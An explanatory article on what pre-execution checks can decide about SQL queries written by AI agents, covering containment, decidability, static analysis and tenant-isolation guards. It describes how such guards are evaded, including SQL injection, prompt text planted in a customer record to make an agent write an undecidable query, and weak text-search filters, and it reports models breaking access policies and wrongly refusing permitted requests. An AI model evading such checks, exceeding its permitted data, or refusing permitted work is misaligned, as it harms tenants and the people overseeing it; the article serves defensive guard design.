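# What checks before execution can and cannot decide about queries written by AI agents

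## Queries, policies and what a check before execution must decide

A pre-execution check examines a database query before any of it runs, then accepts it, rejects it or gives no verdict. Researchers built such checks for web applications in the mid-2000s. They matter more now because AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, write their own queries and run them on live data. How much a check can establish depends on the property being checked, and in some cases the limit is mathematically proven, so no better tool can remove it.

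### Tables, constraints and statements

A relational database stores data in tables with named columns, and each row holds one value per column. The schema defines the tables, their columns and the type of each column. The rows present at a given moment make up a database instance, and one schema has infinitely many possible instances, including the empty one. SQL is the standard language for reading and changing the rows.

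Take a company that hosts online shops for many client businesses and keeps all their data in the same two tables. Each client business is a tenant with a number. Here is a very small instance:

| orders: id | tenant | customer | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 90 |

| customers: id | tenant | email |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | ana@mail |
| 20 | 8 | bo@mail |

An AI agent works for tenant 7. It answers questions from that shop's staff, and it should touch no other tenant's data.

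An integrity constraint is a declared rule that every permitted instance satisfies; the database system refuses any change that would break it. In this database, every column must hold a value. The column `id` is a key in both tables, so no two rows of a table share an `id`. The column `orders.customer` is a foreign key, which means its value must be the `id` of some row in `customers`. These constraints do not require an order and its customer to belong to the same tenant. The designers could require this by adding a foreign key on the pair of customer and tenant, but we assume that they have not.

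A query, strictly speaking, only reads: it takes an instance and returns rows. A write (`INSERT`, `UPDATE` or `DELETE`) turns one instance into another. People often say "query" for both. A policy is a rule about what the agent may read, reveal or change, and the simplest policy for tenant 7 has the form of a query itself:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE tenant = 7
```

The star stands for all columns. A matching query on `customers` covers the other table.

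### From fixed templates to new statements

In an ordinary application, a programmer writes each query once and leaves a gap for the user's input, such as `SELECT amount FROM orders WHERE tenant = 7 AND customer = ` followed by whatever the user types. A user who types `10` gets that customer's orders. A user who types `10 OR 1=1` gets every tenant's orders, because SQL groups `AND` before `OR` and `1=1` is always true. This is SQL injection, and the classic defences against it compare the finished query with the programmer's template.

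Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), put markers around each piece of user input and then parsed the finished query. The input had to fill exactly one node of the parse tree. `10` passes this test as a single number, but `10 OR 1=1` fails because it changes the structure around the number. Their definition treats the constant parts of the query as the programmer's intention, so a `DROP TABLE` that the programmer wrote by mistake does not count as an attack. Halfond and Orso's tool, described in *AMNESIA* (2005), used the program's source code as its standard. It found each place where the program sends a query, built an automaton of the keyword sequences possible there, and blocked any query that did not fit at run time. On seven web applications, it stopped all 1,470 attacks and let through all 3,500 legitimate accesses.

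Neither method works when an agent writes the query, because the program around the model has one line that sends whatever string the model produced. Su and Wassermann's markers would enclose the entire statement, so the grammar would have to allow all statements or none. Halfond and Orso's analysis would find no keywords in the program from which to build its automaton.

The volume of queries is different too. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports on 44 attempts by OpenAI's o3 model at tasks that each needed data from two separate databases. The model used an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt. Only 1.26 of these were attempts to answer the whole task; in most of the others, the model inspected tables and columns or tested part of a query. The study is small and the model is now old, but the results suggest that a check has to handle a stream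 of short-lived statements, most of which nobody will read.

Usually there is no approved query to compare the agent's query with. Gadgil, Gupta and Nair (2026) point out that anyone who had a translation known to be correct would use it. Their system, *SeQLean*, which checks SQL with the proof language Lean, has a model translate the same question twice, in different styles, and tries to prove that the two queries always return the same result. Agreement is good evidence, since two wrong queries would have to be wrong in exactly the same way, but a misreading of the question that both translations share would still get through. For some questions, no right query exists. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, built a benchmark of 400 business questions, of which only 184 have an accepted answer. For the rest, the agent should ask what the user means, decline or refuse. For instance,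 "revenue" may match two metrics that the company defines differently.

### Correct queries and safe queries

*Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) distinguishes two properties that a check might test for, correctness and safety. A query is correct if it derives the result the user wanted, and safe if the rules on how data may be used allow it. In the paper's example, an agent preparing a tax return enters the full price of a steak dinner as a business expense. The user may have asked for exactly that, but the tax rules in the example allow only half. The paper also describes an agent that serves customer A and must never use or show customer B's data, and the tenant 7 agent is in the same situation. If someone asks the tenant 7 agent to compare the shop's sales with tenant 8's, a query that adds up both is correct but unsafe. A query that fetches the shop's smallest order when the user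 asked for the largest is safe but incorrect.

A check before execution mostly cannot decide whether a query is correct. A correct query is a formal statement that matches an informal intent, and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, concludes that no mechanism inside the data system can establish that match. Safety is more promising, because an organisation can write its policy once, in advance, for all queries.

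Models sometimes violate an access policy even when they are told what it is. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Yang and their colleagues (2026) gave models a question and a list of the tables, columns and operations that the user's role permits. GPT-5, a 2025 model, committed violations in 10.49% of cases on the BIRD benchmark and 17.84% on the harder LiveSQLBench. It wrongly refused permitted requests in 0.68% and 4.53% of cases, respectively. The violation rates count queries that exceed the role's permissions, but also any query the model writes when the reference query needs forbidden data, even if the model's query uses only permitted data. GPT-5-mini had about 194 violations per run on BIRD, and in about 126 of them the query used only permitted columns. Those queries were safe in Summers and Wu's sense but did not answer the question.

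### A property of every instance

A pre-execution check works from the text of the query, the schema and the constraints. It does not have the rows, and the rows may change between the check and the run in any case. So the property has to hold on every instance that satisfies the constraints. For a policy about rows, with $Q$ the agent's query, $P$ the policy query and $\Sigma$ the set of constraints, the question is whether

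$$Q(I) \subseteq P(I) \quad \text{for every instance } I \text{ that satisfies } \Sigma.$$

This requirement is called containment. $Q$ is contained in $P$ if, on every database instance, $P$ returns every row that $Q$ returns. On the two orders above, `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE amount < 60` returns only order 1, which tenant 7 may see. But the query is not contained in $P$, because it would also return tenant 8's order if that order's amount were 40 instead of 90. Adding `tenant = 7 AND` before the condition makes containment hold. Containment is a strict requirement, so a check will reject some queries that would have done no harm on today's data.

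Constraints change the answer by ruling instances out. Here the agent filters on the customer's tenant instead of the order's:

```
SELECT orders.* FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer = customers.id
WHERE customers.tenant = 7
```

This query is safe on the small instance, but the declared constraints permit an order of tenant 8 that points to customer 10, who belongs to tenant 7, and the query would return that order. If the designers add the rule that an order and its customer share a tenant, no such instance remains and the query is contained in the policy. The verdict therefore depends on the constraints, and a proof of safety does not apply if the real data break a rule it assumes. SeQLean addresses this by listing every assumption in the theorem it proves.

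Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every instance. The conditions `amount > 60` and `amount >= 60` select the same row when the two orders have amounts of 50 and 90, but they select different rows when an order has an amount of exactly 60. Gadgil and colleagues use this kind of difference to explain why tests on random data are inadequate. Such a test reveals the difference only if the data includes the borderline row and that row also meets all the other conditions in the query.

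What "the same result" means depends on how one treats duplicates. Suppose both orders belong to tenant 7 and both have an amount of 50. Then `SELECT amount FROM orders` returns 50 twice, while `SELECT DISTINCT amount FROM orders` returns it once. Under set semantics, which ignores duplicate rows, the two results are equal. Under bag semantics, which counts duplicates as SQL does by default, they differ, and an agent that adds up the column gets 100 from one and 50 from the other. SeQLean uses set semantics, on the ground that real tables seldom contain duplicate rows. That is fair for the tables, but `orders` has no duplicate rows here either; they appear when the query drops the `id` column. For the row policy the choice hardly matters, since a permitted row is still permitted when it comes back twice. For equivalence it can matter a great deal. (Under set semantics, two queries are equivalent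 exactly when each is contained in the other.)

Other safety properties lead to questions of their own:

| Property | Question about the tenant 7 agent's statement |
|---|---|
| Statement type and columns | Does it only read, and only from columns the agent may use? |
| Permitted rows | Does every row it returns belong to tenant 7? |
| Equivalence | Does it always return the same result as a query that someone has approved? |
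| Disclosure | Can a reader of the answer learn something about tenant 8, even if no row of tenant 8 appears in it? |
| Effect of writes | Does it leave other tenants' rows alone and the constraints intact? |
| Cost | How long can it run, and how many rows can it return? |

A query can return only permitted rows and still reveal information about other rows. For example, a query might return tenant 7's orders only if tenant 8 has an order above 80. Every row it returns is permitted, but whether any rows come back reveals information about tenant 8's orders.

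### Decidability

A check can't try infinitely many instances, so it needs another way to reach the answer. Whether one exists depends on the property and the kind of query. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm halts with the right answer on every input, and undecidable otherwise. Some undecidable questions are semi-decidable: some algorithm halts with "yes" whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no.

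Whether two SQL queries differ is semi-decidable, at least if they contain nothing random. A procedure can run both queries on every finite database instance, from the smallest up, and stop when the results disagree. This search eventually stops if the queries differ but runs forever if they are equivalent, so it can never prove equivalence. No second procedure can confirm every equivalent pair, because running the two side by side would then decide equivalence, which is undecidable for SQL as a whole. A counterexample finder, which reports "different" or "unsafe" only when it can show an instance that proves it, can therefore in principle find every difference if it has unlimited time. A prover, which reports "equivalent" or "safe" only when that is true, will always miss some cases.

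It is easy to read too much into this. Undecidability means that no single algorithm settles all cases. It does not make any particular case hopeless, and many are trivial. Take a query of the form

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE tenant = 7 AND ( ... )
```

where the brackets hold any complete condition, with subqueries nested ten deep if you like. Every row it returns has tenant 7, and nobody needs to understand the condition to see that. Gadgil and colleagues say outright that no automatic procedure can prove every true equivalence, and aim for a large share of the cases that come up in practice. In one of their examples, two queries that join an orders table to a customers table have the same five conditions in a different order, and a single command proves them equivalent. There are also restricted kinds of query for which the general question is decidable. Containment is decidable for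 conjunctive queries, which use only joins, equality conditions and a choice of output columns.

### Three verdicts and two errors

A check can go wrong by accepting an unsafe query or by rejecting a safe one. If the property is undecidable, any check that always halts with "safe" or "unsafe" must make one of these errors on some input, because otherwise it would decide the property. A check can avoid both errors if it may also answer "unknown", for example when it runs out of time, when the query uses a function it does not model, or when a search through small instances finds no violation.

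A search that finds no discrepancy should not count as a pass. The verifier in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) returns "Nonconforming" with a discrepancy that others can reproduce, "Not Refuted" with a statement of how far the search went, or "Inconclusive" with a reason. If a query passes a random test, the verifier returns at most "Not Refuted".

Few developers measure both how often a check rejects correct queries and how often it passes wrong ones. Lee measured both for a layer of fixed rules that inspects the query before it runs and the result afterwards, and that tests for correctness more than for safety. The layer rejected none of 140 queries known to be right, which is consistent with a true rejection rate of up to about 2%. Of the answers it passed, 14 of 86 were wrong on the development data and 8 of 24 on the validation data. The data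 are synthetic and the samples small, but the imbalance is large, so a check that rarely rejects correct queries may still pass many wrong ones.

Anyone who puts a check in front of a database has to decide what to do with queries it marks "unknown". Rejecting them all is safe but would often interrupt the agent. If a tenth of queries came back "unknown", independently of one another, an attempt with 13 queries would hit at least one rejection about three times in four. Accepting them keeps the agent working, but someone who can influence the agent, for example through text planted in a customer record, could then bypass the check by getting the agent to write a query too complicated for the check to decide. Other options are to ask the agent for a simpler version, to let the query run under a control that acts during execution, such as Summers and Wu's Data Flow Control, or to pass it to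 a person. A person can review a few such queries a day, but probably not a few per task.

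## What can be read off the query text and the schema

Some safety questions don't depend on the rows a query will process, such as whether it is a single statement, whether it contains a command that changes data, and which columns it uses. A static analyzer, which examines code without running it, can answer these from the query text and the catalogue, the system tables in which a database records its tables, columns, views and functions.

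### From a string to a list of names

The analyzer first parses the string, which means that it turns the characters into a syntax tree according to the grammar of SQL. Take this query from the tenant 7 agent:

```
SELECT c.email FROM customers AS c WHERE c.tenant = 7
```

The tree has a SELECT at its root, with an output list, a source and a condition below it. Parsing depends only on the grammar. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database system, the parser does not look anything up in the catalogue, so the query would parse even if no table called `customers` existed.

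The analyzer next resolves each name in the query. It finds that `c` stands for `customers`, which has the columns `email` and `tenant`. It also finds columns that the query uses but doesn't name. For example, `SELECT * FROM customers` returns every email address without mentioning `email`, and `orders NATURAL JOIN customers` compares the `id` and `tenant` columns of the two tables only because their names match.

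A name may also refer to a view, a stored query that other queries can use like a table. Suppose the designers have defined this one:

```
CREATE VIEW contacts AS
SELECT id, tenant, email AS address FROM customers
```

If `contacts` is a view that shows `customers.email` as `address`, then `SELECT address FROM contacts` reads `customers.email` without naming the table or the column. The analyzer has to replace the view with its definition, and repeat this if the definition uses other views. PostgreSQL does the same internally, in its rewriter. interdb.jp's *Overview*, part of an online guide to PostgreSQL, lists a parser, an analyzer, a rewriter that applies stored rules, a planner and an executor. A guard outside the database needs its own up-to-date copy of the view definitions.

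In the first query above, the analyzer finds one SELECT statement, the table `customers`, the columns `email` and `tenant`, and no function except the equals operator. It rejects the query if any of these is not on the allowlist of what the agent may use. HeimdaLLM, an open-source package for checking SQL from language models, works in roughly this order. It confirms that the statement is a SELECT, resolves the aliases, and then checks the selected columns, the row limit, the joins, the required conditions and the functions.

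HeimdaLLM also edits queries by removing forbidden columns and adding or lowering the row limit. These edits keep the agent working but can change the answer. In the package's own example, a query adds up a customer's film rentals by month with a limit of ten rows, so someone who rented films in every month of a year would see only ten months. sql-guardrail, a similar package, never rewrites a query. It returns a reason for each refusal, which the application can pass back to the model.

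All of this takes little computation. PostgreSQL's parser is generated by a tool called bison, whose standard parsers read the query once from left to right, so parsing time grows roughly in proportion to the query's length. The analyzer then looks up each name. If each of 30 nested views refers twice to the one below it, expanding them fully produces over 500 million copies of the lowest one, but the analyzer can list the tables and columns by visiting each view only once.

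### Mentioning a column and depending on it

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Queries to Insights*, write such a check as a single formula. Their system answers questions about road crashes in Wisconsin, and it runs a query $Q$ only if all three parts of the formula are true:

$$R(Q) \;\wedge\; \big(C(Q) \subseteq S\big) \;\wedge\; D(Q)$$

$R(Q)$ means that $Q$ is a single read-only statement, and $D(Q)$ means that $Q$ follows Oracle's SQL grammar. $C(Q)$ is the set of columns $Q$ uses, and $S$ is the set of columns in the schema. If $S$ is instead the set of columns the agent may use, the formula enforces a column policy.

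If "read-only" means that the statement contains no data-changing command, all three conditions are decidable, because each depends only on one finite tree and a finite list of names. The analyzer never returns "unknown", and it makes neither kind of error as long as its parser and catalogue match the database's.

A check on the syntax tree has to look at the whole tree. In PostgreSQL, a WITH clause, which names an intermediate result for later use in the same query, may contain a DELETE, so the first word is not enough to tell what a query does. Rules about the first word also reject harmless queries. *HarnessSQL* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to work through a harness, the program that passes a model's queries to the database and returns the results. The harness refused any query whose first token was not SELECT, WITH or EXPLAIN. Of the 34,936 queries in the training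 data, 3,989 failed, 3,230 of them only because they began with a comment. That is 9% of all queries and more than one per task. A check on the syntax tree would avoid these refusals, since the tree does not include comments.

Some commands manage the database, for example by creating a table or changing a permission. PostgreSQL generally passes these through name resolution untransformed, according to a comment in the source file *analyze.c*. An analyzer that relies on the resolved tree therefore gets no list of columns for them and has to allow or refuse them by type. If the agent only answers questions, the analyzer can refuse them all.

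A column can affect the answer without appearing in the output. Suppose the tenant 7 agent may not use email addresses. This query returns only customer numbers, but they show whose address begins with "a":

```
SELECT id FROM customers WHERE tenant = 7 AND email LIKE 'a%'
```

So the check has to cover columns used in conditions, joins and sorting too. HeimdaLLM's *Constraint Validator* has one rule for selected columns and another for columns in conditions. The second rule matches the first by default, but the developer can change it. sql-guardrail can block a column wherever it appears in a query.

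If a banned column appears nowhere in a query after view expansion, and no function the query calls reads it, its values cannot affect the result. However, a query can mention the column without its result depending on it. For example, the condition `email = email` reveals nothing in our database, where every column must hold a value, because it is true for every row. A check that bans any mention of `email` still rejects it. It is undecidable whether the result of an arbitrary SQL query depends on a column, but it is easy to decide whether the query mentions one. The only errors a ban on mentions makes are rejections of queries whose results don't depend on the column.

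### The tenant filter as a rule about syntax

The row policy is harder, because it concerns what a condition means. A crude guard might search the query for the text `tenant = 7`. This query contains it:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE tenant = 7 OR amount > 60
```

On the small instance, the query returns both orders, including tenant 8's order of 90. The syntax tree has an OR at the top of the condition, so a row can qualify without meeting the tenant condition.

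A better rule is to require `tenant = 7` as one of the conditions joined by AND at the top level of the filter. Every row that passes the filter then has tenant 7, whatever the other conditions are.

The rule has to hold for each use of a table separately. In `FROM orders AS a JOIN orders AS b ON a.customer = b.customer WHERE a.tenant = 7`, the filter restricts `a` but not `b`. A UNION combines the results of two queries, and both need the filter. An outer join keeps rows even where its condition fails, so a filter placed in that condition may remove nothing. sql-guardrail's rule requires the filter for every alias of a table, in the WHERE clause or in the condition of an inner join.

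If every use of `orders` and `customers` has the filter, including those in subqueries, the query gives the same result as if the other tenants' rows did not exist, apart from error messages and running time. This guarantee is stronger than the row policy requires. Filtering every use also rules out the earlier query that returns tenant 7's orders only if tenant 8 has an order above 80, because its subquery would have to read tenant 8's rows.

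The cost is that the rule rejects harmless queries. The agent might restrict the tenant through a join:

```
SELECT orders.* FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer = customers.id
  AND orders.tenant = customers.tenant
WHERE customers.tenant = 7
```

Each order returned has the same tenant as its customer, and that tenant is 7. But the condition `orders.tenant = 7` does not appear, so the rule rejects the query. Here is how the text search and the AND rule for `orders` treat this and some other cases:

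| Query on `orders` | Only tenant 7's orders, on every instance? | Text search | AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `WHERE tenant = 7 AND amount < 60` | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| `WHERE tenant = 7 OR amount > 60` | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| `WHERE tenant IN (7)` | Yes | Rejects | Rejects |
| `WHERE (tenant = 7 AND amount < 60) OR (tenant = 7 AND amount > 80)` | Yes | Accepts | Rejects |
| The join above | Yes | Accepts | Rejects |
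| The join above without `orders.tenant = customers.tenant` | No | Accepts | Rejects |

For joins, HeimdaLLM lets the developer list several acceptable conditions, and a query needs to include only one of them. In the documentation's example, a film rental database, a model may filter on the customer number in either the `customer` table or the `rental` table. The developer has to choose these alternatives carefully. If our designers accepted `customers.tenant = 7` as an alternative, the guard would pass the last query in the table, even though our schema lets an order and its customer belong to different tenants.

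An analyzer can do better by following equalities. From `orders.tenant = customers.tenant` and `customers.tenant = 7`, it can conclude that `orders.tenant = 7`, which takes little time and correctly separates the last two queries in the table. Special rules could also handle `IN (7)` and the repeated filter, but the same condition can always be written another way, so the general approach is a semantic test for containment. Often it is enough to tell the agent which form the guard accepts, and a false rejection then takes one more attempt to fix.

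Rules of this kind don't help if the tenant number, 7, is wrong. sql-guardrail's documentation requires that the number come from the user's authenticated session, never from the model.

### When a SELECT changes data

A SELECT statement with no INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE anywhere in its tree can still change the database by calling a function. Suppose the function `archive_order` copies an order to another table and deletes the original. Then `SELECT archive_order(id) FROM orders WHERE tenant = 7` removes all of tenant 7's orders from the `orders` table. The tree contains the function's name but not its body, where the DELETE is.

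The volatility label that PostgreSQL stores in its catalogue for each function is of some help. According to PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories*, a VOLATILE function "can do anything, including modifying the database", and a function is volatile unless its author declares otherwise. A copy of the same chapter from Crunchy Data, a company that supports PostgreSQL, adds that a query evaluates a volatile function again at every row where it needs the value, so the number of changes can depend on the data. A STABLE function cannot modify the database and returns the same result for the same arguments within a statement, and the third label, IMMUTABLE, is stricter still.

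These labels exist mainly for the optimizer, which can call a stable function once instead of many times. The documentation describes a label as a promise about the function's behaviour, so a guard that relies on it will be wrong if the function's author chose the wrong label. Reading the function's code does not always show whether it writes, since it is undecidable whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a command that writes.

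Refusing every volatile function would be safe if the labels are right, but it would exclude useful ones. CockroachDB, another database system with the same three labels, lists `random` and `nextval` as examples of volatile operators in its documentation on pkg.go.dev. `nextval` advances a stored counter, while `random` only produces a number. HeimdaLLM and sql-guardrail therefore both offer allowlists of functions. HeimdaLLM's developers compiled its default list by hand, and sql-guardrail's list is optional. The query can also be run in a read-only transaction, in which the database itself blocks changes to its tables.

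When an agent has write access, its queries can change tables they don't name, because the database may run triggers. A trigger is code that runs automatically when a statement changes a table. For example, an UPDATE on `orders` may set off a trigger that changes `customers`. The analyzer therefore has to look up the triggers on each table the statement changes, and then the triggers on the tables those triggers change.

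The analyzer must also interpret the query exactly as the database will. *Post-SQLFix* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool that checks and repairs SQL from language models, reports that the same generated queries produced 68 errors in MySQL and 117 in PostgreSQL. PostgreSQL converts unquoted names to lower case, so an unquoted `CustomerID` does not match a column of that name. It also rejects some type conversions that MySQL performs silently, and it raises an error on division by zero where MySQL returns null. An analyzer that assumes the wrong dialect may therefore approve a query that fails, or resolve a name differently from the database.

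### Valid queries with wrong answers

Post-SQLFix uses three layers of static checks to find errors in queries. The first checks that the query parses. The second checks the structure of the clauses and rejects, for example, a query that takes the maximum of a count directly. The third checks that names exist, types fit and foreign keys connect the tables. On the BIRD benchmark, the rule for names fired 239 times, the foreign-key rule 71 times and the parsing rule 21 times, so most of the faults it found were columns or tables that did not exist or were out of scope. The checker does not cover recursive queries or window functions, which compute a value over neighbouring rows.

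With one SQL generator built on a small model, the number of queries that failed to run fell from 306 to 16 out of 1,534, but accuracy rose only from 45.89% to 52.87%. Close to half of the queries then ran without error but returned a wrong result.

In one of the paper's examples, a model had to find the district of the account behind order 33333. While repairing its query, the model dropped the WHERE clause, and the new version was valid but returned the district for every order. Post-SQLFix caught the mistake by comparing the new version with the old one. A guard that receives only a first draft has no earlier version to compare it with, although a required tenant filter would at least keep the result within one tenant.

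Some faults depend on values that the schema does not list. Nine draft reference queries for Zhu and colleagues' benchmark tested whether a flag was equal to 'N', a value that never occurs in those columns. Such a query passes every check on names and types but returns no rows. Post-SQLFix leaves these cases to a later step, which runs the filters on the data if the result is empty.

In Zhu and colleagues' own tests, the best model answered 80.7% of 300 questions correctly. Only three of its queries failed to run, so about 55 ran but gave a wrong answer. A typical error is ranking counties by number of crashes when the question asks for a ranking weighted by severity. The models in both papers are small by current standards. Stronger models would make fewer such errors, but the static checks would be no better at finding those that remain.

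Yang and colleagues divide the checks in a similar way. Their checklist uses the query text and schema to confirm that there is a single read-only statement, that its tables and columns exist, and that each join has a condition. They check during or after execution whether the query finishes and whether the result has the expected columns and a plausible number of rows. In an audit of runs on 135 tasks, the 60-second limit stopped 35 queries, while the rule against multiple statements blocked two calls.

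Lee measured the combined error rates of two sets of rules and found no false rejections, but 22 of the 110 answers that passed were wrong. Before execution, the agent rejects queries with data-changing commands, unknown tables or columns, undefined aliases, retired columns, or joins that the company's definitions forbid. After execution, it checks that the query applied the required filters and period, and that the result is not empty and contains no impossible values. The 22 wrong answers passed both sets, so the rules applied before execution would have let through at least these 22 on their own. Both sets also rely on the same definitions of business terms, so a mistake in a definition can escape both.

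On the final test data, the agent returned 37 answers, 13 of which were wrong. All 13 were to questions that it should have declined or asked the user to clarify, and its 24 answers to answerable questions were correct. This result is weaker evidence than a clean test would give, because the test data had partly influenced the agent's design. Lee removed five phrases from the agent's vocabulary that could only have come from that data.

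The static rules rejected no reference queries, but Lee had adjusted the rules to accept those queries. An earlier version rejected correct queries from two groups of questions because it did not allow tables with no direct key between them to occur together. Lee corrected the rule and added a test that every reference query must pass. The foreign-key rule in Post-SQLFix could also reject correct queries in databases whose designers never declared their foreign keys.

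Lee's results give little evidence about safety rules. Eight of the test questions invited a write or another prohibited action, but none of the six systems, including the four that had none of the agent's rules, tried to run a prohibited statement.

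## Deciding whether a query stays within its permitted rows

The filter rule, which requires the tenant filter on every use of a table, rejects some safe queries. A semantic check directly tests whether the agent's query $Q$ is contained in the policy query $P$. For conjunctive queries (joins, equality conditions and a choice of columns), an algorithm can always decide this correctly. If $Q$ is not contained in $P$, the algorithm also produces a small database instance on which $Q$ returns a forbidden row.

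$P$ and $Q$ can be compared only if they return the same columns. If the agent asks only for amounts, or for amounts next to email addresses, the check can change $Q$ to return full rows from one table and compare the changed query with that table's policy. It then does the same for every other table that contributes to the output.

### Queries as patterns

A conjunctive query describes a pattern of rows, and database theorists write it with a variable for each unknown value. The policy for `orders` becomes

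$$P(i, 7, c, a) \leftarrow \text{orders}(i, 7, c, a)$$

which means: return $(i, 7, c, a)$ if `orders` contains that row. The agent's query that joins orders with customers, but filters only on `customers.tenant = 7`, becomes

$$Q(i, t, c, a) \leftarrow \text{orders}(i, t, c, a),\ \text{customers}(c, 7, e)$$

An expression such as $\text{customers}(c, 7, e)$ is an atom, and a query has one atom for each table reference. The join condition `orders.customer = customers.id` is represented by the shared variable $c$. This notation removes differences in how a condition is written, so `tenant IN (7)` and `tenant = 7` both put a 7 in the second position.

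The database evaluates a query by searching for values for the variables that turn every atom into a stored row. On the instance with two orders, $Q$ has one match, with $i = 1$, $t = 7$, $c = 10$, $a = 50$ and $e$ = ana@mail, so it returns order 1.

A homomorphism from $P$ to $Q$ is the same kind of replacement, but it maps into the query $Q$ instead of the data. It replaces each variable of $P$ with a variable or constant of $Q$ and leaves constants unchanged. It must turn every atom of $P$ into an atom of $Q$ and the output row of $P$ into the output row of $Q$.

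Chandra and Merlin (1977), in *Optimal Implementation of Conjunctive Queries in Relational Data Bases*, proved that two conjunctive queries are equivalent exactly when there are homomorphisms in both directions. The one-way version, which Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *Database Theory*, call the Homomorphism Theorem, is what a row policy needs:

$$Q \subseteq P \quad \text{if and only if there is a homomorphism from } P \text{ to } Q.$$

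The homomorphism runs from the policy to the agent's query. The theorem assumes set semantics, which ignores duplicates. *Attacking Diophantus* (Konstantinidis, Li and Mogavero, 2026) reports that it is still an open question whether containment of conjunctive queries is decidable when duplicates count, but a row policy does not depend on duplicates.

Chandra and Merlin were interested in speed rather than safety. Their opening example is a yes-or-no query with six variables and nine atoms, all on one table $R$. The obvious method tries every combination of values for the variables, which takes time proportional to $n^6$ for $n$ values. But a homomorphism can map all nine atoms to a single one, so the query only checks whether $R$ contains any row.

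### The agent's query as a database

A simple way to look for a homomorphism is to replace each variable of $Q$ with a distinct value that appears in neither query, and store the resulting atoms as rows. These rows form the canonical database of $Q$. $Q$ is contained in $P$ exactly if running $P$ on this database returns the row obtained by making the same replacements in $Q$'s output.

For the join above, we can take 3, 8, 30 and 40 as the new values for the order, its tenant, its customer and its amount:

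| orders: id | tenant | customer | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 30 | 40 |

| customers: id | tenant | email |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | cy@mail |

On these two rows, the agent's query returns order 3 because customer 30 belongs to tenant 7, but the policy query returns nothing because the order belongs to tenant 8. The rows therefore prove that containment fails. They also satisfy every constraint declared so far, since no `id` repeats within a table and the order's customer exists. The company's database could contain such rows, so the guard can show them to the agent as the reason for the refusal.

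If the agent adds the condition `orders.tenant = customers.tenant`, the canonical database instead contains an order belonging to tenant 7. The policy query returns that order, so the check accepts the agent's query, even though the filter rule rejects it.

The check also accepts this one:

```
SELECT a.* FROM orders AS a
JOIN orders AS b ON a.customer = b.customer
WHERE a.tenant = 7
```

The filter rule rejects the query because the alias `b` has no filter, even though every row the query returns is an order of tenant 7. But SQL returns each of these orders once for every order with the same customer, including any from other tenants, so the number of copies reveals something about rows the agent isn't allowed to see.

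### Why one small database is enough

The theorem lets us test containment on one instance instead of infinitely many. To prove it, suppose first that $Q$ is contained in $P$. Then on every instance, including the canonical database, $P$ returns every row that $Q$ returns. $Q$ returns its expected row on the canonical database, since that database consists of exactly the rows that $Q$ requires. So $P$ returns that row too.

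For the other direction, suppose that $P$ returns the expected row on the canonical database. The match that produces this row sends the atoms of $P$ to atoms of $Q$, so it is a homomorphism $h$ from $P$ to $Q$. Take any instance and any row $r$ that $Q$ returns on it. Some match $g$ sends the atoms of $Q$ to stored rows and the output of $Q$ to $r$. Applying $h$ and then $g$ sends the atoms of $P$ to stored rows and the output of $P$ to $r$, so $P$ also returns $r$.

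Therefore, if a counterexample exists, at least one has no more rows than the query has table references. For a query that joins four tables, a counterexample of at most four rows is enough. The canonical database is built to contain the necessary combination of rows, whereas random test data may not include it.

The argument depends on two assumptions that can fail in real schemas. The first is that a new value is available for each variable. If a declared rule fixed the tenant column at 7, every query that returns rows of `orders` would satisfy the policy, but the check would still build a row with another tenant and reject the query. The second is that every value equals itself, which is not true of null, SQL's marker for a missing value. A policy that joins `orders` to itself on `amount` would drop an order with no amount, but the homomorphism test treats that order as matching itself.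 Our example database has no nulls, but many real ones do, so a checker has to treat columns that allow nulls separately.

### How long the test takes

Containment of conjunctive queries is NP-complete. Verifying a proposed homomorphism is easy, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case. Chandra and Merlin proved that running a conjunctive query is NP-hard, using the clique problem, which asks whether a graph has $k$ points that are all connected to each other. Arenas and colleagues show that running a query and testing containment can each be turned into the other. Testing containment becomes running a query on the canonical database, and running a query becomes testing containment when the rows of the database are read as the atoms of another query.

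The hardness of the check depends on the length of the queries. The check never reads the stored data, so a table with a billion orders doesn't slow it down. Chandra and Merlin point out that queries are usually much shorter than the database, so a long analysis of a query can be worthwhile.

The check is easier still for a guard, because the organisation writes the policy and can keep it short. If $P$ has $m$ atoms and no table occurs more than $n$ times in $Q$, there are at most $n^m$ ways to send the atoms of $P$ to atoms of $Q$. The tenant policy has a single atom, so the check compares it with each use of `orders` in turn. With a three-atom policy and a query that uses no table more than ten times, there are at most 1,000 combinations. For a fixed policy, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the agent's query, so an attacker can't force exponential running time by getting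 the agent to write a long list of joins.

Long policies can also be checked quickly if they are acyclic, meaning that their atoms can be arranged in a tree so that the atoms containing any one variable are connected. Yannakakis's algorithm evaluates an acyclic query in time roughly proportional to the length of the query multiplied by the size of the database, which here is the tiny canonical one. Arenas and colleagues note that tree-shaped queries are much more common in practice than the cliques used in the hardness proof.

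### Queries with alternatives

Agents also write `OR` and `UNION`, which conjunctive queries don't allow. One can rewrite such a query as a union of conjunctive queries, with one branch for each alternative. For example, the condition `tenant = 7 OR customer = 10` gives one branch for tenant 7's orders and another for customer 10's.

A union $Q$ is contained in a union $P$ if and only if each branch of $Q$ is contained in a single branch of $P$. The proof uses the canonical database of one branch of $Q$. If $P$ returns the expected row on that database, one of $P$'s branches must have produced it, and the homomorphism from that branch to the branch of $Q$ proves containment on every instance. In the example, the only order in the canonical database of the branch for customer 10 belongs to a new tenant. The policy query does not return that order, so the check rejects the whole query.

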